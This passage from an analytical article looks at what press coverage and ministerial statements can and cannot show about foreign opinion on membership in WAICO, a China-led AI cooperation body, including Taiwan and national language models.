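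Taiwan is an extreme case, because Beijing claims the island as its own territory and does not count it among the "other nations" whose culture Xi promised to respect. Kazakhstan has also developed national language models, according to Omirgazy, and is a founding member of WAICO, so a country can have its own model and good relations with China. Those relations would face a harder test if a WAICO member's model gave answers about Taiwan or Xinjiang that Beijing disliked.

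### What the coverage can show about opinion

News reports are good evidence of what editors printed and which account of the speech was easy to find, but not of what people in these countries thought. If an editor in Doha ran a Reuters report, that probably shows only that the editor found it useful. The editor may have kept the original headline only because nobody had time to write another.

Statements by ministers are better evidence of official policy, though a minister who has just signed an agreement will naturally praise it. Antara, RRI and Prensa Latina are state outlets, so their enthusiasm for membership partly reflects that of their governments. The Sun in Nigeria is a private newspaper, but its website has a "China News" section. The file name of the picture with Paulinus's report on the signing shows that the picture came through WhatsApp less than half an hour before publication.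 Someone may have supplied it to the paper, but the file name does not identify the sender.

Commentators express their own views, and Qazi and Muhammad disagree even though both are Pakistani. English-language articles also reach only a small and relatively educated part of the public in countries such as Ethiopia and Indonesia, where most people follow the news in other languages. It would take a survey to find out whether Indonesians would accept worse access to American models in return for Chinese training.
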